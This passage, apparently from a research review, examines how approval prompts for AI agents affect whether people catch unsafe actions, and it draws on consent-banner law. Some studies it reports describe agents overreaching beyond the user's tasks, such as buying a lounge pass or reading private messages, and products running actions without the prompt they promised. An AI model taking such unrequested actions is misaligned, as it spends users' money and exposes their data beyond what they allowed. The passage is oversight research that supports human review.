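If 20 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, as in the earlier example, and these rates still hold, people using the linked interface would refuse about six more unsafe requests than with the conventional prompt, but also 57 more acceptable ones. With the prompt restyled to favour refusal, they would refuse the same six unsafe requests but about 200 more acceptable ones. The linked interface would add 17 seconds per decision, or nearly five hours of review time per 1,000 requests.

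The linked interface probably did better partly because people using it were more cautious. If people using the conventional prompt had been just as reluctant to approve acceptable requests, they would have approved about 43% of the unsafe ones. Caution could therefore explain roughly 12 points of the 31-point difference in unsafe approvals, and better judgement could explain the rest.

These estimates are imprecise. If all the decisions are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gain in d′ runs from about zero to 1.1, and the interval for the rise in c runs from 0.3 to 0.8. Both intervals should be wider, because each person made 12 decisions and those decisions aren't independent. Pooling people with different thresholds also tends to underestimate d′ for a typical person.

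Still, the evidence that the richer prompt made people more cautious is stronger than the evidence that it improved their judgement. Better information should mainly help people tell violations from acceptable actions, but here it also seems to have made them less willing to approve actions in general. Perhaps people who noticed more violations came to expect them. If so, the extra caution might fade in real work, where violations are rare.

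### Letting people write the rules in advance

Another way to change a prompt is to show it less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The user's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

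One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions on its own and left the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the person. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

People who wrote rules blocked 40% of the overreach, compared with 54% for those who had the model's help and 60% for those asked about every action. After adjustment, the gap between writing rules and being asked every time was 20.1 points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between writing rules and having the model's help was not reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

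Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still went to an approval prompt. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Approval rates at the prompts are hard to compare because this group saw only the actions that its rules sent to a person. The blocking rates avoid that problem because they also count the actions that a "never" rule stopped, so the gap can't be due to people with strict rules dropping out of the prompt data.

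Yan can't say what does explain it, because the three systems differed in several ways at once. Assignment was also not fully random, since the last people to join all went into the rule-writing group to even out the group sizes. Without these late recruits, the gap between writing rules and being asked every time was 25.0 points, so the recruits did not create it.

For the rule on private information, 23 of the 35 people in the group chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". None of the tasks needed private information, so "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions without hindering the work. When the assistant then asked those 23 people, 15 let it read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages. Yan suggests that "ask" looks like a cautious compromise because it sits between "allow" and "never", although it only postpones the decision. The study did not test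 whether this middle position affects people's choices.

People sometimes approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants how the assistant should handle several of these actions. In 56 cases, a person in the rule-writing group was later prompted about an action they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of them. The prompts described each action in plain language and recommended nothing, so people can depart from their earlier preferences even when the design doesn't push them towards approval.

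Results from the group with the model's help also cast some doubt on the idea that people review more carefully when they see fewer, riskier prompts. Seven of their 10 prompts concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 for the people who reviewed everything. They still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the 40% in the other group. A session of 10 or 18 prompts is probably too short for much habituation, so fewer prompts could still help people who would otherwise see hundreds.

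Broad categories may be part of the difficulty, since one rule for all spending applies to both a ride the user requested and a lounge pass they didn't. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) proposes changing the prompt's options, not just its styling, by offering narrower permissions. For example, if a user keeps allowing an agent to read individual files in a project, the system can offer a rule that lets the agent read other non-sensitive files in the same folder, but not change them or send them anywhere.

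Other researchers want software to learn how people answer permission requests. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in various situations and trained a model that predicted their decisions correctly 85.1% of the time. But the model was trained to match people's choices, and the researchers found that people often granted too much or too little access. A system trained on answers to a prompt that encourages approval would learn to approve too much as well.

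The timing of a prompt may also matter. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment with 48 people, who preferred confirming an agent's work at points during a task to confirming it all at the end. Their preference may differ from what helps them catch mistakes.

### Recommendations and the effort of disagreeing

Some prompts also label the action low risk or suggest an answer. In the word-puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller, described earlier, advice from an AI made people more inclined to say yes but did not significantly change how well they judged. A shift of the same size on Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt would raise the unsafe approval rate from 55% to between 62% and 68%. This estimate is again hypothetical, because puzzles are a very different task.

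In the same experiment, people who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their threshold further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, while people without advice did not. Participants who knew more about the task performed better but did not have a stricter threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public, so the result may not hold for professional programmers reading commands.

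Participants who explored the evidence without receiving a recommendation kept about the same threshold as people who had no help. If this carries over to approval prompts, showing reviewers the relevant facts would be safer than showing them a verdict. The linked interface also shows facts rather than a verdict.

The effort needed to disagree can also move the threshold. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people each check ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and put errors in some of them. Half of the participants only had to mark each figure as right or wrong. The other half also had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong.

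People who had to supply the correct value rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so they let more errors through. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and the time they spent. The abstract emphasizes the accepted errors, but the full results look more like a higher threshold for rejecting figures, with no sign that people became worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. The researchers describe the tendency to avoid the extra work as weak.

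The nearest equivalent in an approval prompt would be a "No" button that requires a written reason. Even without that requirement, a programmer who refuses a command often has to work out what the agent should do instead. Only refusing takes this extra work, which would matter more than in the emissions task if approving a bad command does more damage than refusing a good one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct them, so that the judges have no reason to avoid saying no.

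Half of the participants could win a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but this had no meaningful effect. Participants with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors. Detection also depended on the kind of error. People caught 82% of figures with wrong digits but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules, which they had to understand to notice the problem. A dangerous command can be similarly hard to catch because nothing in its text looks wrong.

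### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Supervisors can also encounter styling indirectly, through the websites an agent visits. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites that each contained one dark pattern. They asked 22 people to complete eight tasks themselves and to supervise OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight. Participants supervised by watching a recording of the agent and skipping the rest if they disagreed with what it was doing.

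The table shows the share of people who avoided the manipulation for the patterns closest to styling and for two others that many people failed to avoid.

| Dark pattern on the website | Working alone | Supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visual emphasis on one option | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| Extra steps | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmful preselected setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
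| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

People working alone were much more likely to be influenced by a preselected setting than by visual emphasis, which fits the results from consent banners. The extra steps manipulated nobody, unlike the extra screens on those banners. But people had to complete the steps to finish a task they had agreed to do, so they avoided the manipulation by completing them. Each figure comes from only about 11 people, and each pattern appeared on a different site with a different task, so the ranking is rough.

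Across all 16 sites, the share of people who avoided the manipulation was higher with supervision on ten, the same on four and lower on two. (The text of the paper gives 14 improvements, but its own table includes four sites where everyone avoided the manipulation either way.)

Tang and colleagues attribute the supervisors' improvement to caution. People often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and stopping counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they never spotted it. Noticing more does not explain the improvement, because supervisors said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had chosen and missed the alternatives on the page.

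This resembles a stricter approval threshold. But every website in the study was manipulative, so the researchers could not count how often the same caution would have stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong. Operator was also the most cautious of the six agents they had tested, and it paused for confirmation on some of the sites where people did worst alone.

Operator paused to ask before important steps such as placing an order, and these pauses are the part of the study closest to an approval prompt. When it asked, participants almost always examined what it was about to do. Between requests, they mostly accepted its choices, and 13 of the 22 said they had to guess why it had made them.

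## What should a deployer check before restyling an approval prompt?

An AI system's provider is the company that makes it, and its deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. A firm whose programmers use Claude Code gets the prompt that Anthropic designed. But a deployer that builds its own agent on a provider's toolkit, such as a travel company making a booking agent, usually has to design the prompt itself, including the colours, the order of the answers and the default.

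### Who draws the dialog

Anthropic's toolkit for developers pauses the agent when Claude requests a tool that no earlier rule has already allowed or denied. It then passes the tool's name and exact input to a function written by the deployer, which can show them to a person for approval. The deployer controls everything the person sees, but the function must return "allow" or "deny".

In Anthropic's sample code, the person types "y" to approve, and any other input counts as a refusal. A deployer who replaces this with two buttons has to decide what a stray keypress or a closed window does. The deployer's code can also alter a command after the person approves it. Anthropic suggests using this to clean up file paths or add limits, but the command that runs can then differ from the one on the screen. If the deployer provides no way to approve, Anthropic's toolkit denies the call. The toolkit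 in Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* works much the same way and has no interactive prompt of its own by default.

In the toolkit described in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a developer marks a tool as needing approval, and the run pauses until the deployer's application approves or rejects the call. OpenAI's sample code prints "Approval required" and then approves every waiting call without asking anyone. The sample is presumably meant to show the mechanics, but if a developer copied it unchanged, no person would review the calls.

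Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and software. MCP leaves the design of the approval prompt to whoever builds the application, but recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show a tool's inputs before running it. The MCP overview states that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and only words in capitals have formal force in the standard. MCP's maintainers also acknowledge that the protocol can't enforce such principles.

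The Model Context Protocol is stricter when an outside service asks the user for information. It requires clear options to decline and to cancel, and it records an explicit refusal separately from a closed window. But the service may also suggest default values, which the application should fill in for the user. A form can therefore appear with a box already ticked, and a deployer who checks only its own screens would miss it.

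Tool descriptions need similar care. Under the protocol, applications should not trust a service's description of its tool unless they trust the service. If a redesign replaces the raw input with a description, people may end up basing their decision on a sentence written by the tool's supplier.

Deployers who use a finished product have less control over styling but can still influence which requests reach people. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, organisations that use the code editor VS Code can require manual approval for chosen tools and block the settings that skip prompts.

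### What current products look like

Michael and Roesner tested their five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They set up each agent in a clean environment and, if it had any permissions, granted a few, such as access to a Gmail account made for the test. They then assigned it tasks under every available setting, withdrew the permissions, and checked whether the agent had lost them.

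The products tended towards the extremes of asking for approval often or using an automated reviewer that users could barely control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve one in advance. Codex had a clearly labelled setting for automated review, which was off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asked for permission to delete files in a folder. Despite the warning in that prompt, a task that had been given this permission still had it when the researchers reopened it after starting a new task.

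Michael and Roesner did not compare button styles, and restyling would not have fixed any of these problems. Before changing any colours, a deployer should repeat their kind of walkthrough, first checking whether the prompt appears at all. The Claude chatbot, for example, created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval". In VS Code sessions that use GitHub's Copilot agent, the software can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it consults the user's rules, so a command that the user has marked for approval may run without a prompt.

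The table draws on the companies' own documentation of the answers that people see: Anthropic's for Claude Code, GitHub's for its command-line agent, Microsoft's page on approvals and *Explore Agentic Development* for VS Code, and Snowflake's *Permission modes*. The last row is Amazon's recommended design.

| Prompt | Ways to approve | Ways to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes; yes, and don't ask again for matching commands; yes, and switch to auto mode | No (last line), or the Esc key |
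| Copilot CLI | Yes; yes, and approve the tool for the rest of the session | No, with instructions for Copilot (last line) |
| VS Code, terminal commands | Allow Once (the default action), with broader approvals in a dropdown | Skip |
| Snowflake's agent | Allow once; allow for session; always allow | Reject |
| Cloudscape | Allow, with a separate selector for once, this chat or always | Cancel, or the close button |

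Claude Code and Copilot CLI list the option to refuse below two or three options to approve. Moving "accept" to the top of consent banners raised acceptance by two to four percentage points, but nobody has measured the effect of order in a keyboard menu that people use all day.

Similar answers can also permit very different things. GitHub warns that someone who approves `rm ./this-file.txt` for the session in Copilot CLI also lets the agent delete anything else with `rm`. Claude Code offers a standing approval only when the prompt can show everything it would allow. *Human in the Loop*, a document on the Strands Agents developer toolkit, describes how a deployer can let people type "t" for "trust", which approves the current call and later calls to the same tool for the rest of the session. A deployer who makes such an answer more prominent can therefore affect later actions as well as the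 one on the screen.

Cloudscape and Microsoft both separate the decision from how long it lasts, and both list a single use first, but their defaults differ. Cloudscape warns against preselecting approval for risky operations and recommends putting the keyboard focus on the prompt's heading. In Copilot sessions, Microsoft makes "Allow Once" the default action for terminal commands, even though VS Code runs many harmless commands without asking, so those that reach the prompt are more likely to be risky. Microsoft may mean only that "Allow Once" is the main part of a button with a dropdown, so a deployer copying the design would need to check whether pressing Enter selects it.

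The guidance also differs on what should happen if nobody answers. Cloudscape recommends cancelling the request and reporting that nothing ran, while Anthropic's toolkit can wait indefinitely. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to block the action if the review times out.

### How a deployer comes to favour "Allow"

A deployer can design a prompt that favours approval without meaning to deceive anyone. Interface designers usually give a dialog one primary button, in a solid brand colour, for the action that moves the user forward, and make the other button an outline or plain text. This does little harm when the choice is between "Save" and "Cancel", but a designer who uses the same template for an approval prompt makes "Allow" more prominent out of habit.

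Users also press for fewer interruptions. Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025) quotes a user who complained of clicking "Continue" "like it's my full-time job". Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, replied with a setting that approves every tool call automatically. In GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals*, a plan for the company's own agent, developers extended "Approve for Session" from some tool calls to all of them and proposed recording how people use the option. Such records measure a feature's popularity but not the safety of the actions it let through.

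Companies often choose between designs with an A/B test, in which they show each version to a random group of users and keep the one that scores better on a chosen measure. If the measure is completed tasks, they will tend to favour whichever prompt people approve more readily.

In a hypothetical test against the conventional prompt from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a brighter "Allow" button raises the unsafe approval rate from 55% to 65%. That is an odds ratio of about 1.5, close to several of the estimates for highlighting on consent banners. Because the example holds sensitivity constant, the benign approval rate also rises, to 95%. It also assumes that 2% of requests are unsafe, each task involves five requests, and a single refusal ends the task.

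| Measure | Conventional prompt | Brighter "Allow" |
|---|---|---|
| Benign approval rate | 91.7% | 95% |
| Unsafe approval rate | 55% | 65% |
| Tasks completed | 62% | 75% |
| Unsafe actions approved per 1,000 requests | 11 | 13 |

The company would need only about 205 tasks per design for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in completed tasks. Each group would see about 18 unsafe requests in those tasks, and would approve about nine of them with the old design or twelve with the new one. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The company would also not see this difference, because nobody has labelled the requests as safe or unsafe, and a task counts as a success even if someone approved an unsafe action in it.

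With the brighter button, people would approve 33 more acceptable actions per 1,000 requests, or about 16 for each additional unsafe one. That might be a good trade for searches but a terrible one for bank transfers. An A/B test on completed tasks measures only the benefit, not the harm from unsafe approvals.

### Checks that need no participants

A deployer can find some problems by comparing the old and new prompts. Both should show the exact action, and refusing should take no more clicks or keystrokes than approving. Testers should check what the agent does when they press Enter as soon as the prompt opens, when they close the window, and when they leave without answering. They should repeat these tests on a phone and with the keyboard alone, since a design can hide "No" on only some devices. They should also compare the command shown in the prompt with the log of what ran.

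These checks detect obstruction and accidental approvals, which are the faults most likely to matter, based on the evidence from banners. They can't measure how much a change in colour or order affects people's decisions.

### Running a planted-action test

To measure that, the deployer can randomly assign people to the old or new design and have them work with the agent on a practice project. During the session, the deployer's code shows one planted approval request that isn't connected to a tool call, records the answer and lets the work continue.

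The planted request should resemble a mistake the agent could make, such as deleting a shared branch during a cleanup, and both groups should see the same one. It should also be rare, since people who see a dangerous request every few minutes will be watching for the next one.

The deployer can measure the benign approval rate from the ordinary requests in the same sessions, as long as they decide beforehand which requests are acceptable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* is a useful model. The study labelled all 18 of its actions in advance, showed them in one of two orders, and registered its rules for excluding participants before the analysis. With both approval rates, the deployer can calculate d′ and c and tell whether a new design made people more careless, more cautious or better at judging.

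The number of people required depends on how small a change the deployer wants to detect. Suppose 55% approve the planted request with the old design, and the deployer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%, using the usual 5% significance level. If each person sees one planted request, the number of people per design is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.55)² ≈ 373

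1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The middle bracket measures how much answers vary from person to person, and the last bracket is the difference the test should detect. The test therefore needs 746 people in all. Detecting a difference half as large, five points, would take about 1,530 people per design.

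In Anthropic's planted test, 86.4% of testers approved the dangerous command. The illustrative effect of highlighting calculated earlier would raise that rate to 89.7%. Detecting this rise would take about 1,500 people per design, more than Anthropic's 1,053 testers.

A "not significant" test result also doesn't by itself show that the new design is safe. If 373 people saw each design and 55% of each group approved the planted request, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in approval rates would still include a rise of seven percentage points. The deployer should decide before the test how large a rise it would accept, and adopt the new design only if the whole interval lies below that limit.

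### Testing late in long sessions

A deployer can learn little from a ten-minute test about people who answer prompts all day. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer of the planted commands late in a session than early on. According to Hyrax, a website that covered the test, the automated check blocked about the same share throughout, so the late commands were probably no harder to recognise.

In Anthropic's test, only some people reached 50 prompts. A deployer should have everyone complete a long session, with the planted request placed at random either early or late. People took 16 seconds per decision with Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt. At that rate, answering 50 prompts takes about 13 minutes, plus the time the agent spends working.

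Testing both designs at both points requires four groups, or about 1,500 people if each group has 373. A deployer who can run only two groups should plant the request late if its users answer dozens of prompts a day. If nearly everyone approves it with the old design, the test can't show that the new one is worse, but the deployer will have learned that the old one protects almost nobody.

### Cost and consent

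Elangovan and colleagues paid participants $25 for the first week of their chatbot study and up to $100 for the whole study. At those rates, paying 746 people would cost about $19,000 to $75,000, before staff time. Programmers with relevant experience would probably cost more.

Planting several fake requests per person reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be alike. With four planted requests each and an assumed correlation of 0.3 between a person's answers, the deployer would need about 180 people per design instead of 373. However, someone who spots the first fake may start looking for the next.

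Testing on the deployer's own staff is cheaper than paying volunteers, but employees are less free to refuse. The test works only if people don't know which request is fake. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff the testing period in advance, let them opt out without giving a reason, and explain each fake request soon after they answer it. Managers should see only group results, because people who fear punishment for approving a fake request may refuse anything unfamiliar during the test, and the results won't reflect their normal behaviour. Employment and data protection law may impose further conditions.

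### What small deployers can do

With 50 people per design, a deployer would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe approval rate only if it went from 55% to about 80%. Most small deployers would therefore learn little from their own planted-action test. They could pool participants with other companies that use the same toolkit, or ask the provider to test a standard prompt they can all use.

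A deployer who can't test the prompt with participants can still make all the other checks, and can keep the old design unless there is a good reason to change it. If they do restyle the prompt, two plain buttons of equal size, with neither preselected, carry less risk than a bright "Allow" button.

They can also ask people about their approvals afterwards. At the end of the study in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants saw a list of the actions that had run and marked each one as fine, unwanted or unsure. A small company could do this weekly with real actions. People will miss harms they don't recognise, and the results will not give an unsafe approval rate. But if people often mark approved actions as unwanted, the company has a reason to change the prompt or block those actions.

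## What do the rules on consent banners require, and have they worked?

EU law forbids pre-ticked boxes, and most national authorities also object when a banner offers "Accept" without a way to refuse on the same screen. No EU-wide rule requires the "Accept" and "Reject" buttons to look alike, though many people think one does. Authorities judge the colour of the buttons case by case, and some countries are stricter than others. California has a rule that comes much closer to requiring matching buttons, but websites there rarely need consent for tracking.

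### What counts as consent

Two EU laws govern consent banners. The ePrivacy Directive requires a website to get consent before it stores or reads information on someone's device, unless it needs the information to provide a service the person asked for. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

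This definition doesn't mention buttons or colours, so courts and authorities have had to work out which designs it rules out. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with pre-ticked boxes in its Planet49 ruling of October 2019. Planet49 ran an online lottery in Germany, and its entry form had two boxes. The first, left empty, let sponsors contact the entrant with offers. The second, already ticked, let the company track the entrant's browsing with cookies for advertising. A federation of German consumer organisations sued.

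The Court held that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent, because nobody can tell whether someone who left it ticked agreed, skipped the text or never noticed the box. The Court applied this to any information stored on a device, whether or not it is personal data. The case was about preselection, so the Court did not decide whether one button may be brighter than another or whether the option to refuse may sit on a second screen.

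### What the 2023 task force agreed

In 2021 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, began filing hundreds of complaints about consent banners. National data protection authorities formed a task force to handle them consistently, and the European Data Protection Board, the body in which they cooperate, published the *Report of the work undertaken by the Cookie Banner Taskforce* in 2023. The authorities agreed on much less than a requirement that banners be neutral, although people often cite the report as proof of one.

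They all agreed that pre-ticked boxes do not lead to valid consent, even on a second screen that people reach through "Settings". A "vast majority" also considered it an infringement to show a consent button on any screen without an option to refuse, but a few disagreed because the ePrivacy Directive does not explicitly mention a "reject option".

The authorities objected to text links as a way to refuse only when the link was inside a paragraph with nothing to draw an average user's attention to it, or outside the banner that holds the "Accept" button. The Karlsruhe experiment suggests they had good reason to single out links that are easy to miss.

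The task force agreed that authorities cannot impose a general standard for colour and contrast, and must instead check whether each banner's colours are "obviously misleading". The only example the report gives is a refuse button with so little contrast between text and background that almost nobody could read it. A pale but legible "Reject" beside a bright "Accept" is much less extreme, so many of the banners that Grossman and colleagues called manipulative may be lawful.

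The report also has less authority than many summaries suggest. *EDPB Publishes Report of Cookie Banners Taskforce* (Van Quathem, Oberschelp de Meneses and Valat, 2023) explains that it does not have the same interpretative value as the Board's formal guidance. The authorities describe their positions as a minimum threshold and warn that meeting it does not mean they approve a banner.

### Where national authorities and courts go further

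Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its EU headquarters usually leads a cross-border case. This arrangement does not cover the cookie rule in the ePrivacy Directive, so any national authority can enforce its own country's law against a foreign company.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has used this power most visibly. At the end of 2021 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because people could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. On Facebook, the button for refusing was at the bottom of a second window and read "Accept Cookies". A year later the CNIL fined Microsoft €60 million over its search engine Bing, partly because refusing took two clicks and accepting took one.

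In December 2024 the CNIL also ordered several website publishers to change the design of their banners within a month. Some banners made the option to refuse a link whose colour, size and font gave "Accept" disproportionate emphasis, and others showed the option to accept more than once but the option to refuse only once.

Germany's Administrative Court of Hanover ruled in March 2025 against the publisher of the regional newspaper *Neue Osnabrücker Zeitung*. The first screen of the newspaper's consent banner let readers accept everything or open the settings, but not refuse. The court held that a banner with an "accept all" button needs a clearly visible "reject all" button on the same screen. It also objected to the wording, including a label that combined accepting with closing the banner. This was a first-instance ruling, so it doesn't bind other courts.

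| Design | Planet49 ruling, binding across the EU | Task force view, not binding | Stricter national action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked boxes | No valid consent | No valid consent | None needed |
| "Accept" with no refusal on the same screen | Not decided | Infringement, according to most authorities | French fines, Hanover ruling |
| Refusal as a text link | Not decided | Invalid if people are likely to overlook it | French orders of 2024 |
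| Brighter "Accept" | Not decided | Case by case | French orders of 2024 |

Regulators have been firmest about preselection and hidden refusals, which also changed people's answers far more than colour did in the experiments.

### California's symmetry rule

California's privacy regulations require "symmetry in choice", which means the path to the more private option may not be longer, harder or more time-consuming than the path to the less private one. A banner that offers only "Accept All" and "More Information" fails this test, while one that offers "Accept All" and "Decline All" would pass. A banner also fails if its "yes" button is larger than the "no" button or in a more eye-catching colour. The European task force said it could not impose an explicit rule on prominence like this one.

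The rule allows a company to make the private option easier or more prominent than the alternative. Unlike the European rules, California's generally let a business sell personal data or share it for advertising until the person opts out. The regulations therefore often apply to opt-out forms, which people use to end tracking that has already begun.

California reads the rule literally. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the carmaker American Honda $632,500 for several violations, one of which concerned the cookie settings on its website. Visitors had to move a switch and then confirm the choice to turn off advertising cookies, but they could turn them back on by pressing "Allow All". The agency treated this as a breach of symmetry because opting out took two steps and opting back in took one.

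### Did banners change?

To find out whether enforcement works, researchers would need to audit the same websites before and after it and compare them with similar sites that faced no threat of enforcement. The available audits mostly covered different sites and counted different faults.

Nouwens and colleagues collected the earliest figures, which come from the UK. They found that consent banners still commonly hid the option to refuse and had options already selected after the GDPR took effect.

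The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from noyb, which sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies in May 2021 and gave them a month to fix their banners. It had found no option to refuse on the first screen of 81% of the pages, and colours or contrasts it considered deceptive on 73%. After the month, the companies had corrected 42% of the violations, but 82% of the companies still had at least one. Noyb chose the sites and judged the violations itself, using a stricter standard for colour than the authorities later adopted, and there was no comparison group. Still, the threat of a complaint probably contributed to a change that large within weeks.

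Large fines have changed individual products. A few months after the French decision, Google announced a "reject all" button for its search engine and YouTube, first in France and then in the rest of Europe.

The screenshots that Grossman and colleagues took in December 2024 fit a pattern in which companies correct the faults that authorities clearly penalise and keep those that authorities tolerate, such as a brighter "Accept" button. But the audit cannot show whether highlighting "Accept" became more or less common between 2020 and 2024, because the earlier studies measured it differently.

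Better banners also matter little if websites ignore people's choices. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, used software to find and operate the banners on 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably collected data from people who had refused. The software had to infer what each cookie was for, so some of these cases may be mistakes, but such mistakes could not easily explain so large a share.

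A website may store cookies without consent if they are strictly necessary, but the task force found that some sites put other cookies in this category. The authorities have difficulty checking this because their tools can list a site's cookies but don't show what they do, so officials have to ask the website's owner for documents. Some banners also ask people to refuse cookies and then, on a deeper screen, to object separately to uses of their data that the company bases on its "legitimate interests". The task force warned that people might think they have to refuse twice.

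When the European Commission evaluated the cookie rule in 2022, only three of 30 national regulators thought it worked well.

### The firms that supply the banners

Most websites buy or rent their consent banners from suppliers such as OneTrust and Cookiebot, whose software lets each site choose the buttons, the colours and which boxes are preselected. The same product can therefore produce both lawful and unlawful banners.

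One change to a supplier's standard template can reach thousands of sites, which makes suppliers an efficient place to intervene. The organisation noyb made use of this in 2021 by focusing on OneTrust's customers and sending them instructions for changing the software's settings. But suppliers sell to websites, many of which earn more when visitors accept, so a supplier that offered only neutral banners might lose business to one that did not.

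Regulators have so far mostly acted against the websites. Honda's cookie tool came from OneTrust, but Honda paid the fine. In May 2025 the Californian agency also fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178, partly because its opt-out tool had not worked for 40 days. The agency criticised the company for relying on a supplier's software without checking that it worked.

### Too many requests

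A banner with two equal buttons still interrupts people on every site. The Commission estimates that people in the EU spend about 334 million hours a year on banners. It assumes that each internet user sees 85 banners a month and spends 3.5 seconds on each, or about an hour a year. Both assumptions are rough, so the estimate gives only a sense of scale.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several EU laws on data and technology. Websites would have to let people refuse with a single click. They would then have to respect the answer for six months, Commissioner Michael McGrath said at a news conference reported by RTÉ. The proposal also listed low-risk purposes that would no longer require consent, such as a website counting its own visitors.

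The most ambitious part, Article 88b, would have let people set their preference once in their browser, which would then send it to each website. Websites would have had to obey the signal, and large browser makers would have had four years to provide it, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). News publishers would have been exempt. Farronato and colleagues estimate that such a setting would help people more than any improvement to the banners.

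Opponents worried about who would control the signal. The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback* quotes Polish diplomats who feared a "competitive advantage for the largest technology entities", since those companies make the main browsers. Advertisers had the same concern. DigitalEurope, an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, also objected, criticising the exemptions as too narrow. Euronews (2026) reports another objection, that European businesses would have to spend more on online advertising.

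BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, defended automated signals, telling governments that they were among the few proposals in the package that would simplify anything for consumers. In September 2026 a coalition of 19 organisations, businesses and academics asked the EU to restore Article 88b after governments had removed it from their draft. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, notes that the coalition opposes most of the rest of the package. In its letter, the coalition cites Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that is already legally binding in several US jurisdictions.

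### What the governments agreed in October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position. The Council kept the cookie rule in the ePrivacy Directive instead of moving it to the GDPR, and kept the requirement that people be able to refuse with one click. It dropped the duty to obey browser signals. It also listed six purposes that need no consent, including a website's own anonymous visitor statistics, technical security, and measuring advertisements chosen only to match the page.

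The Council's final position also shortens the wait before a website may ask again, from the Commission's six months to four, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, and Cornelißen. PPC Land reported in June that the governments' draft still had six months. Rijo and Cornelißen say the wait applies after a refusal. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says it applies whether the user accepts or refuses, and adds that Germany wanted only three months, with exceptions. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

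The length of the wait matters because website operators have much more reason to ask again after a refusal than after an acceptance. In the Karlsruhe experiment, about 5% of participants accepted by accident. Suppose a person who always wants to refuse has that chance of accepting by accident at each request, and a website asks as often as the law allows. Over three years, a six-month wait permits six requests, which gives a 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, chance of at least one accidental acceptance. A four-month wait permits nine requests and raises the chance to 37%. This is only an illustration, since real people may learn from a mistake or repeat it every time.

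A wait also doesn't help people visiting a site for the first time, and it may not help those who close a banner without answering, unless closing counts as a refusal. The browser signal would have covered first visits too. The exemptions should remove some banners, but Schöttle and Calabro (2025), in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*, considered even the Commission's original list of exemptions too narrow to end banners soon.

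The one-click rule would settle the disagreement among authorities about banners with no refuse button. It would not by itself require the accept and refuse buttons to look alike, since a pale "Reject" button also takes one click.

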